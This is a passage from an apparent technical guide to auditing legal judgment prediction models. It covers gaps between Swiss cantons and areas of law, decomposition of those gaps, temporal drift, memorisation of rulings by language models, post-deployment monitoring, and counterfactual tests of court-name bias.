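The biggest drop with enough cases to trust is between the first two rows, where Long BERT processes the whole text. Its discarding of everything after 2,048 tokens therefore can't explain that drop, and length is probably a proxy for something else, such as more complicated disputes. Niklaus and colleagues also give scores by length for Hierarchical BERT, but these must contain an error, because they imply an overall accuracy of 42% and the model's reported accuracy is 77.1%.

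Length does not explain the difference between German and French. French facts tend to be longer, yet Hierarchical BERT scores slightly higher on them. Length could contribute to the gap between areas of law, but the paper does not report how long the facts are in each area. If clerks write more in penal law, the extra length would lower scores there, and the gap would be even harder to explain.

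### Training on one group and testing on another

The relationship between facts and outcomes may also differ between groups. For example, a missed deadline might be fatal to an appeal in one area of law and excusable in another. A researcher can look for such differences by training a separate model on each group and testing each model on every group. Niklaus and colleagues did this in their 2022 study, using a multilingual model and translating every training case so that each group had texts in all three languages.

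| Macro-F1 | Tested on public law | Civil law | Penal law | Social law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public law | **56.4** | 52.2 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| Trained on civil law | 44.4 | **64.2** | 45.5 | 43.6 |
| Trained on penal law | 40.8 | 55.8 | **84.5** | 61.1 |
| Trained on social law | 52.6 | 56.6 | 69.0 | **70.2** |
| Trained on all four | 58.0 | 67.2 | 84.4 | 70.2 |

Each column compares different models on the same test cases. In every column, the model trained on that area beats the models trained on other single areas. The differences are large, which fits the idea that each area has its own signs that an appeal will succeed. A model trained on penal law scores 84.5 on penal-law cases but 40.8 on public-law cases, below the roughly 44 it would get by always predicting dismissal.

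The model trained only on public law does at least as well on penal and social law as on public law. This suggests that the public-law test cases are hard to predict from their facts, whatever the training data. If public law were just different from the other areas, this model should do well on it, as the penal-law model does on penal law.

A model may also do poorly on another area of law because of where its cut-off lies. If a model's training data consisted mostly of sentencing appeals, with few texts about building permits or taxes, it may place nearly all permit and tax appeals on the same side of the cut-off. Its macro-F1 would then be low even if it ranked those appeals fairly well. Reporting AUROC for each cell would reveal this.

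The regional results look quite different. These are the scores for six of the eight regions:

| Trained on | Tested on Zürich | North-western | Espace Mittelland | Lémanique | Ticino | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zürich | **65.5** | 68.2 | 62.0 | 57.9 | 63.2 | 54.8 |
| North-western | 66.0 | **67.9** | 61.6 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 55.5 |
| Espace Mittelland | 64.1 | 66.7 | **64.0** | 66.8 | 63.2 | 58.4 |
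| Lémanique | 61.0 | 63.7 | 63.4 | **69.8** | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| Ticino | 55.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 54.7 | **66.0** | 53.1 |
| Federation | 57.5 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 53.5 | **54.9** |
| All eight regions | 69.2 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 65.0 |

The models trained on Zürich and North-western Switzerland are practically interchangeable, and each does slightly better on the other region's cases than that region's own model. This is expected, since the same court decides the appeals from both regions. Even for Ticino, the model trained on the Région lémanique scores higher than the local one, 67.6 to 66.0.

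Niklaus and colleagues found five regions where a model trained on another region's cases beat the local one. They considered whether the number of training cases or the similarity in the mix of legal areas could explain this, but neither explains all five results. Some of the differences are so small that chance could explain them. In Zürich, for instance, the difference is half a point.

Language matters more than the canton in this table. The Zürich model drops to 57.9 on the Région lémanique, where most cases are in French, although its training data includes French translations. Models trained on Espace Mittelland, which has cases in both German and French, do well on both. The weak results of the Ticino and Federation models on other regions are harder to interpret because those two have the fewest training cases.

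Every model scores low in the Federation column. The model trained on federal cases scores 54.9, the best model from another region scores 58.4, and the model trained on all regions scores 65.0, its lowest score for any region. Federal cases appear to be harder to predict. Many of them are public-law cases, which are also harder.

### Splitting a gap into its parts

The cross-tests show that groups differ, but not how much of a gap comes from differences in case mix and how much from differences in the relation between text and outcome. Decomposition methods are used to estimate each part. Suppose canton C is as before, and canton E has the same case mix as canton D but a 20% error rate in penal law.

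| | Canton C | Canton E |
|---|---|---|
| Public law: share (error rate) | 30% (35%) | 70% (35%) |
| Penal law: share (error rate) | 70% (10%) | 30% (20%) |
| Overall error rate | 17.5% | 30.5% |

A simple split of the 13-point gap, which Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, take as their starting point, changes one thing at a time. In terms of areas of law:

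Gap = Σ (E's share − C's share) × C's error rate + Σ E's share × (E's error rate − C's error rate)

The first sum is the effect of the case mix. With canton E's case mix, canton C's error rate would rise from 17.5% to 27.5%, or by 10 percentage points. The second sum is the effect of different error rates on the same kind of case, which here is 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points.

The split depends on the order of the changes, however. If the auditor changes the error rates before the case mix, the same gap splits into six points for case mix and seven for error rates. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so an auditor could choose the more convenient one.

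Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the error rates on a shared case mix that gives most weight to cases common in both groups. If *p* and *q* are a kind of case's shares in the two groups, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to *pq* / (*p* + *q*). For cantons C and E that works out at half public law and half penal law, and the gap has three parts:

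1. Moving from C's case mix to the shared mix, with C's error rates, adds five points (17.5% to 22.5%).
2. Switching from C's error rates to E's, on the shared mix, adds five points (22.5% to 27.5%).
3. Moving from the shared mix to E's case mix, with E's error rates, adds three points (27.5% to 30.5%).

Case mix therefore accounts for eight points and the different error rates for five. The shared mix is also a choice, but it avoids comparing the groups on kinds of case that only one of them has, for which the other group's error rate is unknown.

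Because texts do not fall into two neat categories, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate which group a case comes from. The cases it cannot reliably assign to either group are the kind that both groups share. If the groups are equally large, each case from C gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from E, and vice versa.

This method would fail on unedited Swiss judgments because the facts usually name the lower court. The second classifier would identify the canton almost every time, so the auditor would find no shared cases. The auditor would have to remove the court names or describe the cases by other features, such as area of law, statute and length. Cai and colleagues' method allows this because it works with any set of features.

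The choice of features determines what the result means. If area of law is the only feature, the second part includes every difference within an area, such as different offences, longer texts and better drafting. A large second part therefore doesn't prove that courts treat similar cases differently. That conclusion would require features that capture everything relevant about a case, and no legal dataset comes close to recording all of that.

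*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) separates baseline features from the other inputs, so an auditor could enter the area of law first and then the remaining features. Such detailed methods need a lot of data. Singh and colleagues criticize earlier methods for relying on a known causal structure, simple statistical models or unrealistically large datasets.

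With SHIFT, their own method, the auditor sets a minimum subgroup size and the largest tolerable loss of performance. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup loses more than that because of a changed case mix, and separately because of a changed relation between input and outcome. If it finds one, it tests which features could explain the loss. This suits the Swiss regions, where the gap is small in public law and large in penal law, and an average over both would hide the difference. Neither the Swiss papers nor Chalkidis and colleagues apply a decomposition of this kind. All the methods need a measure that averages over cases, so they can't use macro-F1.

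### Explanations that remain conjecture

Nobody has yet tested the following explanations for the Swiss gaps, although the tests are mostly simple and several need only the existing data.

| Conjecture | Test |
|---|---|
| Penal case law is more settled than public law | Lawyers predict the outcomes of 200 appeals from each area, using the same facts as the classifier. If they do equally well in both, the law is probably not the reason. |
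| Penal-law facts contain more hints of the outcome | Replace the facts with the lower court's own account and see whether penal law loses more than public law. |
| Public-law texts are longer or more complicated | Compare the areas among decisions of up to 512 tokens. |
| Federal penal cases are a different kind of case | Label the offence in each case and standardise by offence. |
| Padding lowered the Italian score in 2021 | Retrain the 2021 model with only the padding changed, at least five times. |
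| Social or economic conditions affect the canton scores | Run a permutation test on the cantons first. If chance explains the spread, there is nothing left to attribute to such conditions. |

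## Testing whether performance changes over time

An auditor can use decided cases to measure performance gaps between cantons or areas of law. But a court that adopts a classifier will use it on future appeals, which may differ from the training cases. This change, called temporal drift, can make a classifier less reliable even if nobody alters it. Comparing scores by year will reveal a decline, but retraining fixes only some of the possible causes.

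### Changes in outcomes, cases and the law

The simplest change is in how often the court approves appeals. In the dataset of Niklaus and colleagues, the approval rate fell from 24% in the training period (2000–2014) to 20% in the test period (2017–2020) for German cases, and from 25% to 19% for French cases. Even if error rates stay the same, a fall of this size can lower macro-F1 by a point or more.

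The cases and their wording can also change. In 2020, for instance, courts began to receive disputes about pandemic restrictions, which had no counterpart in older training data. Standardisation can correct for changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of case, but not for the arrival of a kind that did not exist before.

The law can also change, so that the same facts lead to a different outcome. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of legal reasoning on Korean law, sorts the causes of changed judgments into four types: shifts in the principles behind the law, new statutory text, reinterpretation by precedent, and changed social or factual conditions. An auditor can look up the dates of new statutes and precedents, but principles and social conditions usually shift gradually.

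*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed or lapsed. Many amendments do not affect the answer, however. When the researchers gave 13 language models the current text of an amended statute instead of the text in force at the time, scores fell by 0.45 on a ten-point scale if the amendment had changed the rule, but did not fall if it had changed only the wording.

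An auditor can easily count approvals and compare word frequencies between years, but showing from the decisions alone that a court has changed its view of the law is much harder. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) point out in *ChronosLex*, a study of how legal classifiers perform over time, that this would require several nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find.

### Random, chronological and rolling evaluation

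In a random split, a researcher shuffles all the cases regardless of date, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. The training cases then include decisions from the same months as the test cases, and sometimes from related proceedings. The classifier won't have this advantage when a court uses it on a new appeal, so a random split tends to overstate how well it will perform.

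A chronological split avoids this. The researcher picks two dates, trains on cases before the first, validates on cases between them, and tests on cases after the second.

An early experiment, published in 2020, used a simple word-based classifier on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether a state had violated particular articles of the human rights convention. Its average accuracy was 75% when the cases were split randomly into training and test sets, but only 58% to 68% when it had to predict later cases from earlier ones. The researchers had balanced the outcomes, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

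*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this result may reflect a change in how the court interpreted the law or new kinds of dispute in society. Splitting cases by date can also leave the model with fewer training cases, so some of the fall may be unrelated to time.

A single chronological split has a weakness of its own, because one unusual event can dominate the test period. Santosh and colleagues give Brexit, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine as examples. They recommend a rolling evaluation, which has these steps:

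1. Choose a unit of time, such as a year.
2. Train on all cases up to a given year, using the most recent ones for validation, and test on the following year.
3. Move both periods forward by one year, retrain and test again.
4. Repeat until the data run out, and report the score for each year as well as the average.

This test measures how well a classifier performs if its owner retrains it every year. If a court might buy a classifier and leave it unchanged, the auditor should also test each version on cases from every later year. The table below shows invented results of such tests for Arvenia, the fictional country in the audit plan, where a new procedure act took effect on 1 January 2024. Each figure is the share of approved administrative appeals that the classifier predicts correctly.

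| Last training year | Tested on 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65% | 64% | 55% | 54% |
| 2022 | | 65% | 56% | 55% |
| 2023 | | | 56% | 55% |
| 2024 | | | | 62% |

Each row shows one classifier's performance over time, and each column compares classifiers of different ages on the same appeals. Here performance falls by about a point a year from age alone. The larger fall comes in 2024 and affects every classifier trained without cases under the new act. Training on the 2024 cases recovers seven points in 2025. In a real audit, each later classifier would also have more training cases than the one before, so the auditor should drop the oldest year each time to keep the training sets the same size.

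### Four years of Swiss scores

Niklaus and colleagues scored their German models separately for each test year. Macro-F1 fell by about two points between 2017 and 2020, which they regard as no notable change, probably because the period is so short.

Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the 9,725 German test cases are spread evenly across the years, each year has about 2,430 cases, including 480 approvals. The margin of error on the difference in macro-F1 between two years is then roughly three points, so the true change could range from a gain of one point to a loss of five. A five-point loss in three years would be a serious problem for a court that planned to use the classifier for a decade.

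Niklaus and colleagues also compare the test score of 68.5 with a score of about 70 on the validation cases from 2015 and 2016. But they used those cases to decide when to stop training, which tends to raise the validation score. They did not hold back any cases from 2000 to 2014 for testing, so their results can't show how much performance the models had already lost by 2015.

### Training on old and recent cases

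Santosh and colleagues tested directly whether recent training data are better. They split each training set into an older and a newer half of equal size, trained one model on each and tested both on the same later documents. They did this for six tasks, but only the first in the table involves predicting what a court decided. The Strasbourg training cases date from 2001 to 2016 and the test cases from 2017 to 2019.

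| Macro-F1 | Older half | Newer half | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg: articles violated | 47.7 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Strasbourg: articles allegedly violated | 43.8 | 49.1 | 51.9 |
| EU laws: 21 topics | 59.2 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| EU laws: 127 topics | 38.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| UK laws: 18 topics | 72.9 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| UK laws: 69 topics | 50.5 | 52.4 | 54.9 |

Models trained on the newer half of the cases did better on all six tasks than those trained on the older half. The advantage was 4.6 points for violated articles, but its size is uncertain because the standard deviations were 3.1 and 5.8 points. The newer half's vocabulary was also closer to that of the test documents. Models trained on all the cases did best, so the older cases were still worth keeping.

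Santosh and colleagues then tried to give recent cases more influence without discarding old ones. In incremental training, the model learns from one period at a time in chronological order, starting each period with the weights from the end of the previous one. This helped on three of the six tasks but not on the Strasbourg cases. For violated articles, macro-F1 was 52.4, compared with 53.3 for ordinary training on shuffled cases. The model probably adapted too closely to the latest cases and forgot useful patterns from earlier ones.

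Continual learning adds a safeguard against forgetting what the model learned from older cases. One method mixes stored older cases into each new round of training, and another penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier periods. Compared with ordinary training, the weight penalty raised macro-F1 for violated articles by 2.9 points with the single chronological split, but by only 1.4 points in the rolling evaluation. Santosh and colleagues write that all five continual methods beat ordinary training on every task and measure in the rolling evaluation, but in their own results three of the five had a slightly lower macro-F1 for alleged violations.

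They also tried methods that make a model ignore differences between periods, including Group DRO. In the rolling evaluation, these methods had a lower macro-F1 than ordinary training on all six tasks.

### Ukrainian decisions before and during the war

War can change a court's work abruptly. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea to 2021, and since the full-scale invasion of 2022. Ovcharov trained classifiers to predict from the facts whether the court granted a claim, granted it in part or dismissed it. Within each period, the earliest 80% of the decisions were used for training and the latest 10% for testing.

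Testing each model on all three periods gives a three-by-three table of macro-F1 scores. The scores are for XLM-R Base, a multilingual relative of BERT, and are averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | 2014–2021 | 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | **67.2** | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | **64.1** | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | **60.3** |

The model trained on pre-war decisions drops from 67.2 on pre-war cases to 46.9 on cases since the invasion. Ovcharov treats the whole drop as the cost of drift, but a model trained on decisions since the invasion reaches only 60.3 on the same cases. The loss therefore has two parts:

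- Outdated training: 60.3 − 46.9 = 13.4 points
- A harder period: 67.2 − 60.3 = 6.9 points

Retraining could recover about 13 of the 20 points. These figures are approximate because the score of 46.9 has a standard deviation of 4.1 points between training runs. Ovcharov gives slightly different same-period scores elsewhere in the paper (64.4 before the war and 59.1 since the invasion). With those scores, outdated training accounts for 12 points and the harder period for five, so the conclusion is much the same.

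The change around 2022 looks sudden. The model trained on 2014–2021 scores 48.4 on cases since the invasion, barely better than the pre-war model, despite its much more recent training data. Ovcharov points to martial law, which altered court procedures and deadlines, and to new offences such as collaboration with the enemy. The new offences can't be a direct cause, because the dataset contains no criminal cases.

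Models trained on newer decisions do well on older cases. The model trained on decisions since the invasion scores 69.3 on pre-war cases, two points more than the model trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov attributes this to new law mostly adding to old law without replacing it, so recent decisions still contain much of what a model needs for older ones. That is plausible, but the newer model was also trained on 17% more decisions, which may have raised its score.

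#### Limits of the Ukrainian results

Ovcharov selected 50,000 decisions for each outcome in the two later periods. The pre-war data are less even, with 50,000 claims granted, 50,000 partly granted and 28,000 dismissed. The experiment therefore can't show how real changes in outcome rates affect a classifier, and its scores may not apply to the courts' actual caseload.

A much simpler word-count classifier did better than all the neural models, scoring 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 within the three periods. It uses the full text, while the neural models use only 512 tokens, and Ovcharov suggests that it picks up explicit outcome phrases. If so, it is partly detecting the result rather than predicting it. In earlier work, Ovcharov found that word-count classifiers lost 27.9 points between the pre-war period and the invasion. If that loss started from 86.5, about 17 points came from the harder period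 and only 11 from outdated training. How much of the loss comes from each cause therefore depends on the model as well as on the courts.

Ovcharov also retrained the base model on the three periods in chronological order. Its score on cases since the invasion rose by 16.5 points to 59.7, and its score on pre-war cases rose by 6.2 points. Training in reverse order lowered the score on cases since the invasion by 14.3 points. The chronological results come from two training runs and the reverse-order result from one. For a court that only needs predictions for new cases, chronological retraining had no advantage, because a model trained on recent decisions alone scored 60.3. Ovcharov does not compare either method with training on all three periods at once.

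In another experiment, Ovcharov trained the model on the Swiss cases before the pre-war Ukrainian ones. This raised the scores in all three periods but left the loss at 21.3 points. The paper describes the Swiss dataset as randomly split, but Niklaus and colleagues split it by date.

### Large language models that remember rulings

Contamination can also make a large language model appear to get worse over time. If the model's training text included the ruling in an old case, or news reports about it, the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Its score on old cases then overstates how well it predicts. The score falls on cases decided after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, and this fall looks like drift.

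#### Testing on cases decided after the cutoff

The most direct test uses only cases decided after the model's training cutoff, but developers' stated cutoffs are not always accurate. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of the model OLMo-2 and found that its documents from the US central bank ended in November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. That error was harmless, but training text that ran past the stated cutoff would let remembered cases into the test, so an auditor should leave a margin of several months.

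Later cases may also be harder. To allow for this, the auditor can train a small classifier on cases from before the cutoff and test both models on other cases from before and after it. Suppose the language model's score falls by 12 points and the small classifier's by two. Drift might explain about two points of the language model's fall, and memory could plausibly explain most of the other ten.

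The auditor should also turn off web search. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tested three language models on forecasting questions that nobody could answer until after the models' cutoffs. The models had a search tool limited to pages from before a set date, but later information still got through, partly because web pages often carry the wrong date or change after publication. Information from after the set date accounted for 17% to 19% of the claims in the models' explanations, weighted by each claim's influence on the prediction.

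#### Removing names and asking without the facts

If there are too few recent cases, an auditor can remove the details that identify older ones and see whether the score falls. Demir (2026) did this in *Commit or Abstain?*, where models had to choose which of five legal rulings a US court had cited an earlier case for. One version of each passage had no case names or citations, another contained only the citation, and a third had only the citation removed. Demir concludes that the models know much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge for this task.

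The Swiss court already removes the parties' names from its judgments, but a case number, a date or an unusual set of facts may still identify a case. Removing these details can also remove information that a model could legitimately use, so the auditor should make the same changes to cases decided after the cutoff. If the score falls only for the older cases, the model was probably relying on memory.

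Another test is to give the model only a case number and date and ask for the outcome. The fair comparison is with a model that cannot know the outcome, tested on the same cases, because such a model can still beat random guessing. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Even models whose training text ended before the answer was known reached an AUROC of up to 0.64, because they could make an informed guess from the period. Similarly, a model that has never seen a Swiss case could guess "dismissal" and usually be right.

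Contamination does not always make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small language model, to predict 100 recent decisions of the US Supreme Court. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.75, it scored 0.815. When the model had to check its reasoning for knowledge of later events, it scored 0.813. But this check covers only the model's written explanation, and a remembered ruling could influence the prediction without appearing there.

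### Applying the wrong version of a law

A language model also has to work out which version of a statute applies. This usually depends on when the disputed events took place, so a court may still apply a repealed law years later. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task using Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the courts decided many of these cases under the old statutes because the disputed events happened before the change.

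Huang and colleagues gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the facts and plaintiff's claims from each case and asked which provisions applied. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Most errors came from applying the new code to cases under the old statutes.

The models had the relevant knowledge. They identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the transition rules. A short reminder to consider the timing of events raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 1% to 11% at its highest reasoning setting.

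Other models make the opposite mistake. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, reports that models tested on newly amended statutes relied on outdated legal concepts. Both results may occur because a model tends to apply whichever version of the law appeared most often in its training data. An auditor should therefore score cases under old and new law separately, even when the court decided them in the same year. An average over all of that year's cases could hide almost complete failure on those under the old law.

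### Monitoring after deployment

An audit before adoption can't reveal later changes, so the court has to keep comparing predictions with decisions. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a public website that does this for the European Court of Human Rights. It forecasts decisions from documents that the court publishes early in the proceedings and later shows the forecasts beside the decisions.

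The court should group appeals by filing date and measure performance for each period only after deciding nearly all the appeals filed in it. The first appeals decided are unrepresentative because hopeless ones often end quickly, and likely approvals will also finish early if judges read them first. Judges should also decide a random sample of appeals without seeing the predictions, because seeing a prediction can influence a judge to decide as predicted.

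The schedule below is for the Arvenian court, which receives 2,400 appeals a year and approves a fifth of them. It assumes the classifier correctly predicted 60% of approvals and 80% of dismissals in the original audit, and therefore predicted approval for 28% of appeals. Each trigger is roughly the margin of error for its check.

| When | Check | Trigger for a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Share of new appeals with a prediction of approval | More than 6 points above or below 28% |
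| Every quarter | Approval rate | More than 3 points above or below 20% |
| Every quarter | Share of approvals found | More than 9 points below the audit |
| Every year | Share of approvals found, overall and by area of law | More than 5 points below the audit overall, or 10 points in an area with a quarter of the caseload |
| Every year | Comparison with a newly trained classifier on the same recent appeals | The new classifier is better by more than the margin of error |
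| When the law or the court's procedures change | Scores for the affected appeals before and after the change | Always |
| When the supplier updates the model | All the original comparisons, on cases decided after the new training cutoff | Always |

The monthly check gives the earliest warning because it doesn't have to wait for decisions, but it can't show whether the predictions are wrong. The quarterly check on approvals can, but with only about 120 approvals a quarter it will miss modest declines. It also has roughly a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in five years, even if performance never changes.

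After an alarm, the auditor first checks whether the labels or the document format have changed. If they haven't, the auditor trains a new classifier on recent cases and compares it with the old one on the same appeals. If the new one is clearly better, the court should replace the old one. If both do badly, the appeals have probably become harder to predict, and the court may have to stop using predictions for them.

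Performance is hardest to test after a new statute takes effect, because at first there are no decisions under it. Administrative appeals in Arvenia produce about 120 approvals a year, so it would take nearly a year of decisions to reliably detect even a 15-point fall. Until then, it is safest to read the affected appeals in the order they arrive.

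## Testing whether a model copies differences between courts

A classifier can score equally well on two cantons and still treat identical appeals from them differently, because it has learned which courts the supreme court usually overturns. In the invented example below, the lower court in canton F is weak on tax law and the one in canton G is weak on building law.

| | Canton F | Canton G |
|---|---|---|
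| Tax appeals (approved) | 100 (70) | 100 (30) |
| Building appeals (approved) | 100 (30) | 100 (70) |
| The model predicts approval for | All tax appeals | All building appeals |
| Approvals found | 70% | 70% |
| Dismissals predicted correctly | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy and macro-F1 are also the same in both cantons. But the model used only the subject of each case and the name of the court. If two people filed the same tax appeal, the model would predict approval for the appeal from canton F and dismissal for the one from canton G. This may not matter to a lawyer who only wants to know the odds, but if a court used the predictions to decide which appeals to read first, the appellant from canton G would wait longer because of how other people's cases ended.

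Swiss classifiers can learn differences between courts because the facts of a judgment usually name the lower court. An auditor can check for this with a counterfactual edit test, which changes one detail of a case text, such as the court's name, and records how the prediction changes.

### Lower Court Insertion

Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, designed a test of this kind called Lower Court Insertion. It has four steps:

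1. Legal experts mark where the facts of a decision mention the lower court. The test used 74 decisions from 2017 to 2020, of which 27 were in German, 24 in French and 23 in Italian.
2. The researchers replace the court's name with the names of other lower courts, one at a time. This produced about a thousand edited versions.
3. They run the original and each edited version through the classifier and compare its confidence that the appeal will succeed.
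4. They count how often the predicted outcome flips from approval to dismissal or the other way round.

The court's name is about seven words in a text of about 350, so changing it should have little effect on the predictions of a model that relied on the facts. Santosh and colleagues tested six versions of Hierarchical BERT and averaged the falls and rises in confidence separately. The average shift was between 1.3 and 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model and language. The prediction flipped in a given direction for up to about 5% of the edited versions.

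The Italian results varied most between models. The last column of the table adds the flips in both directions. "Translations" are German and French training cases machine-translated into Italian or, in the last row, into all three languages.

| Model, Italian cases | Macro-F1 | Average fall in confidence | Average rise | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian model | 67.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
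| Italian model with translations | 69.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5% |
| Multilingual model, Italian cases only | 65.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.9% |
| Multilingual model with translations | 69.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 6.4% |
| Multilingual model, all three languages | 70.6 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 9.2% |
| All three languages with translations | 71.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 8.9% |

Training the multilingual model jointly on all three languages raised its Italian score by more than five points but also more than doubled the share of flipped predictions. An auditor who looked only at the score would have seen an improvement for the smallest language group. Santosh and colleagues suggest that the joint model may have overfitted to links between particular courts and outcomes.

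Better scores don't always come with this side effect. Adding translations to the Italian model raised its score by 1.4 points while the average shifts shrank, although flips rose slightly. In German and French, joint training raised both the score and the number of flips, but the average shifts barely grew, and some fell.

#### Few cases and implausible courts

The Italian percentages come from only 23 cases, each with about 14 edited versions. The joint model's prediction flipped for about 29 of the 312 versions, and all of these flips could come from as few as three cases. When the model scores approval and dismissal almost equally, the slightest edit will flip its prediction, so the number of flips depends heavily on how many such cases are in the sample. The sample also contains about as many approvals as dismissals, unlike the court's real caseload.

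The test also lacks a control edit. Changing any seven words may move a model's confidence slightly, and because the test averages rises and falls separately, even meaningless changes produce averages above zero. The published results also combine all the inserted courts, so they don't show whether the model gives appeals a lower chance of success when they come from courts that the Federal Supreme Court rarely overturns. Santosh and colleagues plausibly conclude that the models have learned spurious links between courts and outcomes, but the test shows only that the court's name affects the prediction.

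Some of the edited texts would also make little sense to a lawyer. The social insurance court of Basel-Stadt hears disputes about disability benefits, so a version in which a criminal court ruled on such a benefit describes an impossible case. The model's prediction may change because of this contradiction rather than the inserted court's reputation.

A court's name can also contain legally relevant information. It often indicates the area of law, and the canton it identifies determines which tax or building law applies. The same facts can therefore deserve different outcomes in Zürich and Geneva, and a model that ignored the canton would get at least one of them wrong.

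An auditor can deal with most of these problems by changing the design:

1. Swap only courts of the same kind, such as one cantonal social insurance court for another, and adapt the place names and authorities in the text. Where cantonal law matters, leave the case out.
2. Make a control edit in every case, such as changing an irrelevant date by a day, and count only shifts larger than those the control edits produce.
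3. Average the shift for each inserted court over all the cases and compare it with the court's approval rate in the training data. If the model copies past outcomes, courts with high approval rates will raise its confidence.
4. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole cases, not single versions.

If the effect of a court's name varies between cases with a standard deviation of five points, about 200 cases are enough to reliably detect an average shift of one point. Most of the work is finding the court's name in the text, which a program can do for most Swiss decisions.

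### Edit tests on 16 large language models

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran edit tests on a much larger scale. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and produced 177,100 versions by varying 65 attributes, from the defendant's gender to the judge's religion. They asked a large language model to act as the judge in each version and give a sentence in months. To test the effect of the court's location, for example, they added a statement that the court was in either an urban or a rural area and left the rest of the case unchanged.

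They use three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of judgments for which the model's answer changes when the attribute changes.
- Bias is a change in a consistent direction, such as longer sentences whenever the court is rural. To find it, the researchers fit a regression that compares each judgment only with its own edited versions, using the logarithm of the sentence. They then check whether a model has more significant effects than chance would produce.
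- Imbalanced inaccuracy is a difference in how far the model's sentences are from the real ones.

A model can be biased even if it is equally inaccurate for each group. If the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and the model predicts 100 for men and 200 for women, it is wrong by 50 months for each. Comparing the average size of the errors would show no gap, although the model predicts sentences twice as long for women as for men.

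The main tests covered 15 of the 16 models, with randomness in their answers set as low as possible. Changing an attribute changed the sentence in an average of 15% or 18% of judgments (the paper gives both figures). Fourteen of the 15 models had more statistically significant biases than chance would explain, and 14 had significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

The level of the court and whether the defendant had been subject to compulsory measures before trial, such as detention, were among the attributes that produced the most bias. Attributes of people generally produced more bias than attributes of the case or the procedure. Still, every case or procedural attribute, including whether the court and the crime scene were urban or rural, significantly affected some of the models. When a defendant's household registration from elsewhere affected the sentence, it tended to make it longer, and earlier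 research has found a similar penalty in real Chinese courts.

The result for court level is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with harsher sentences. The words "intermediate court" may also be reasonable evidence that the crime was worse than the summary suggests. The researchers excluded crimes for which the law makes an attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in corruption cases, but they list no exclusions for court level. Some versions of the cases are also implausible, and the researchers instructed the models to follow the inserted sentence if it contradicted the rest of the case.

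The inconsistency figures also need a control, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at the lowest randomness setting, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. To find out how much of the 15% to 18% is due to the edits, an auditor would have to run the unedited cases several times and subtract the rate at which the answers change without edits.

More randomness went with fewer significant biases, probably because randomness hides them. More accurate models were more biased, perhaps because they had learned more from real judgments, including the differences between groups. None was accurate enough for practical use, with an average error of more than five years. The models date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized, so current models may behave differently. Hu and colleagues have released JustEva, a toolkit that lets auditors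 connect newer models and add their own attributes.

### The Legal Inconsistency Coefficient

Edit tests show how a name affects one model's predictions, but they can't show whether courts in different regions decide similar cases differently. Giving the same case files to judges in every region would test this directly, but it is impractical. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a separate model on each region's judgments and applied these "virtual judges" to the same cases.

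They used Chinese criminal cases, in which the same national law should apply everywhere. For each crime, they took equal numbers of cases from seven provincial-level regions, trained one model per region to predict the prison term from the facts, and gave every model the test cases from all seven. The Legal Inconsistency Coefficient measures how much the models disagree. If model *i* of *K* predicts *f*ᵢ(*x*) months for case *x*, and the real sentences in the test group have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

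*F*ᵢ(*x*) = (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − μ) / σ

*S*(*x*) = √[ (1/*K*) × Σ (*F*ᵢ(*x*) − *F̄*(*x*))² ]
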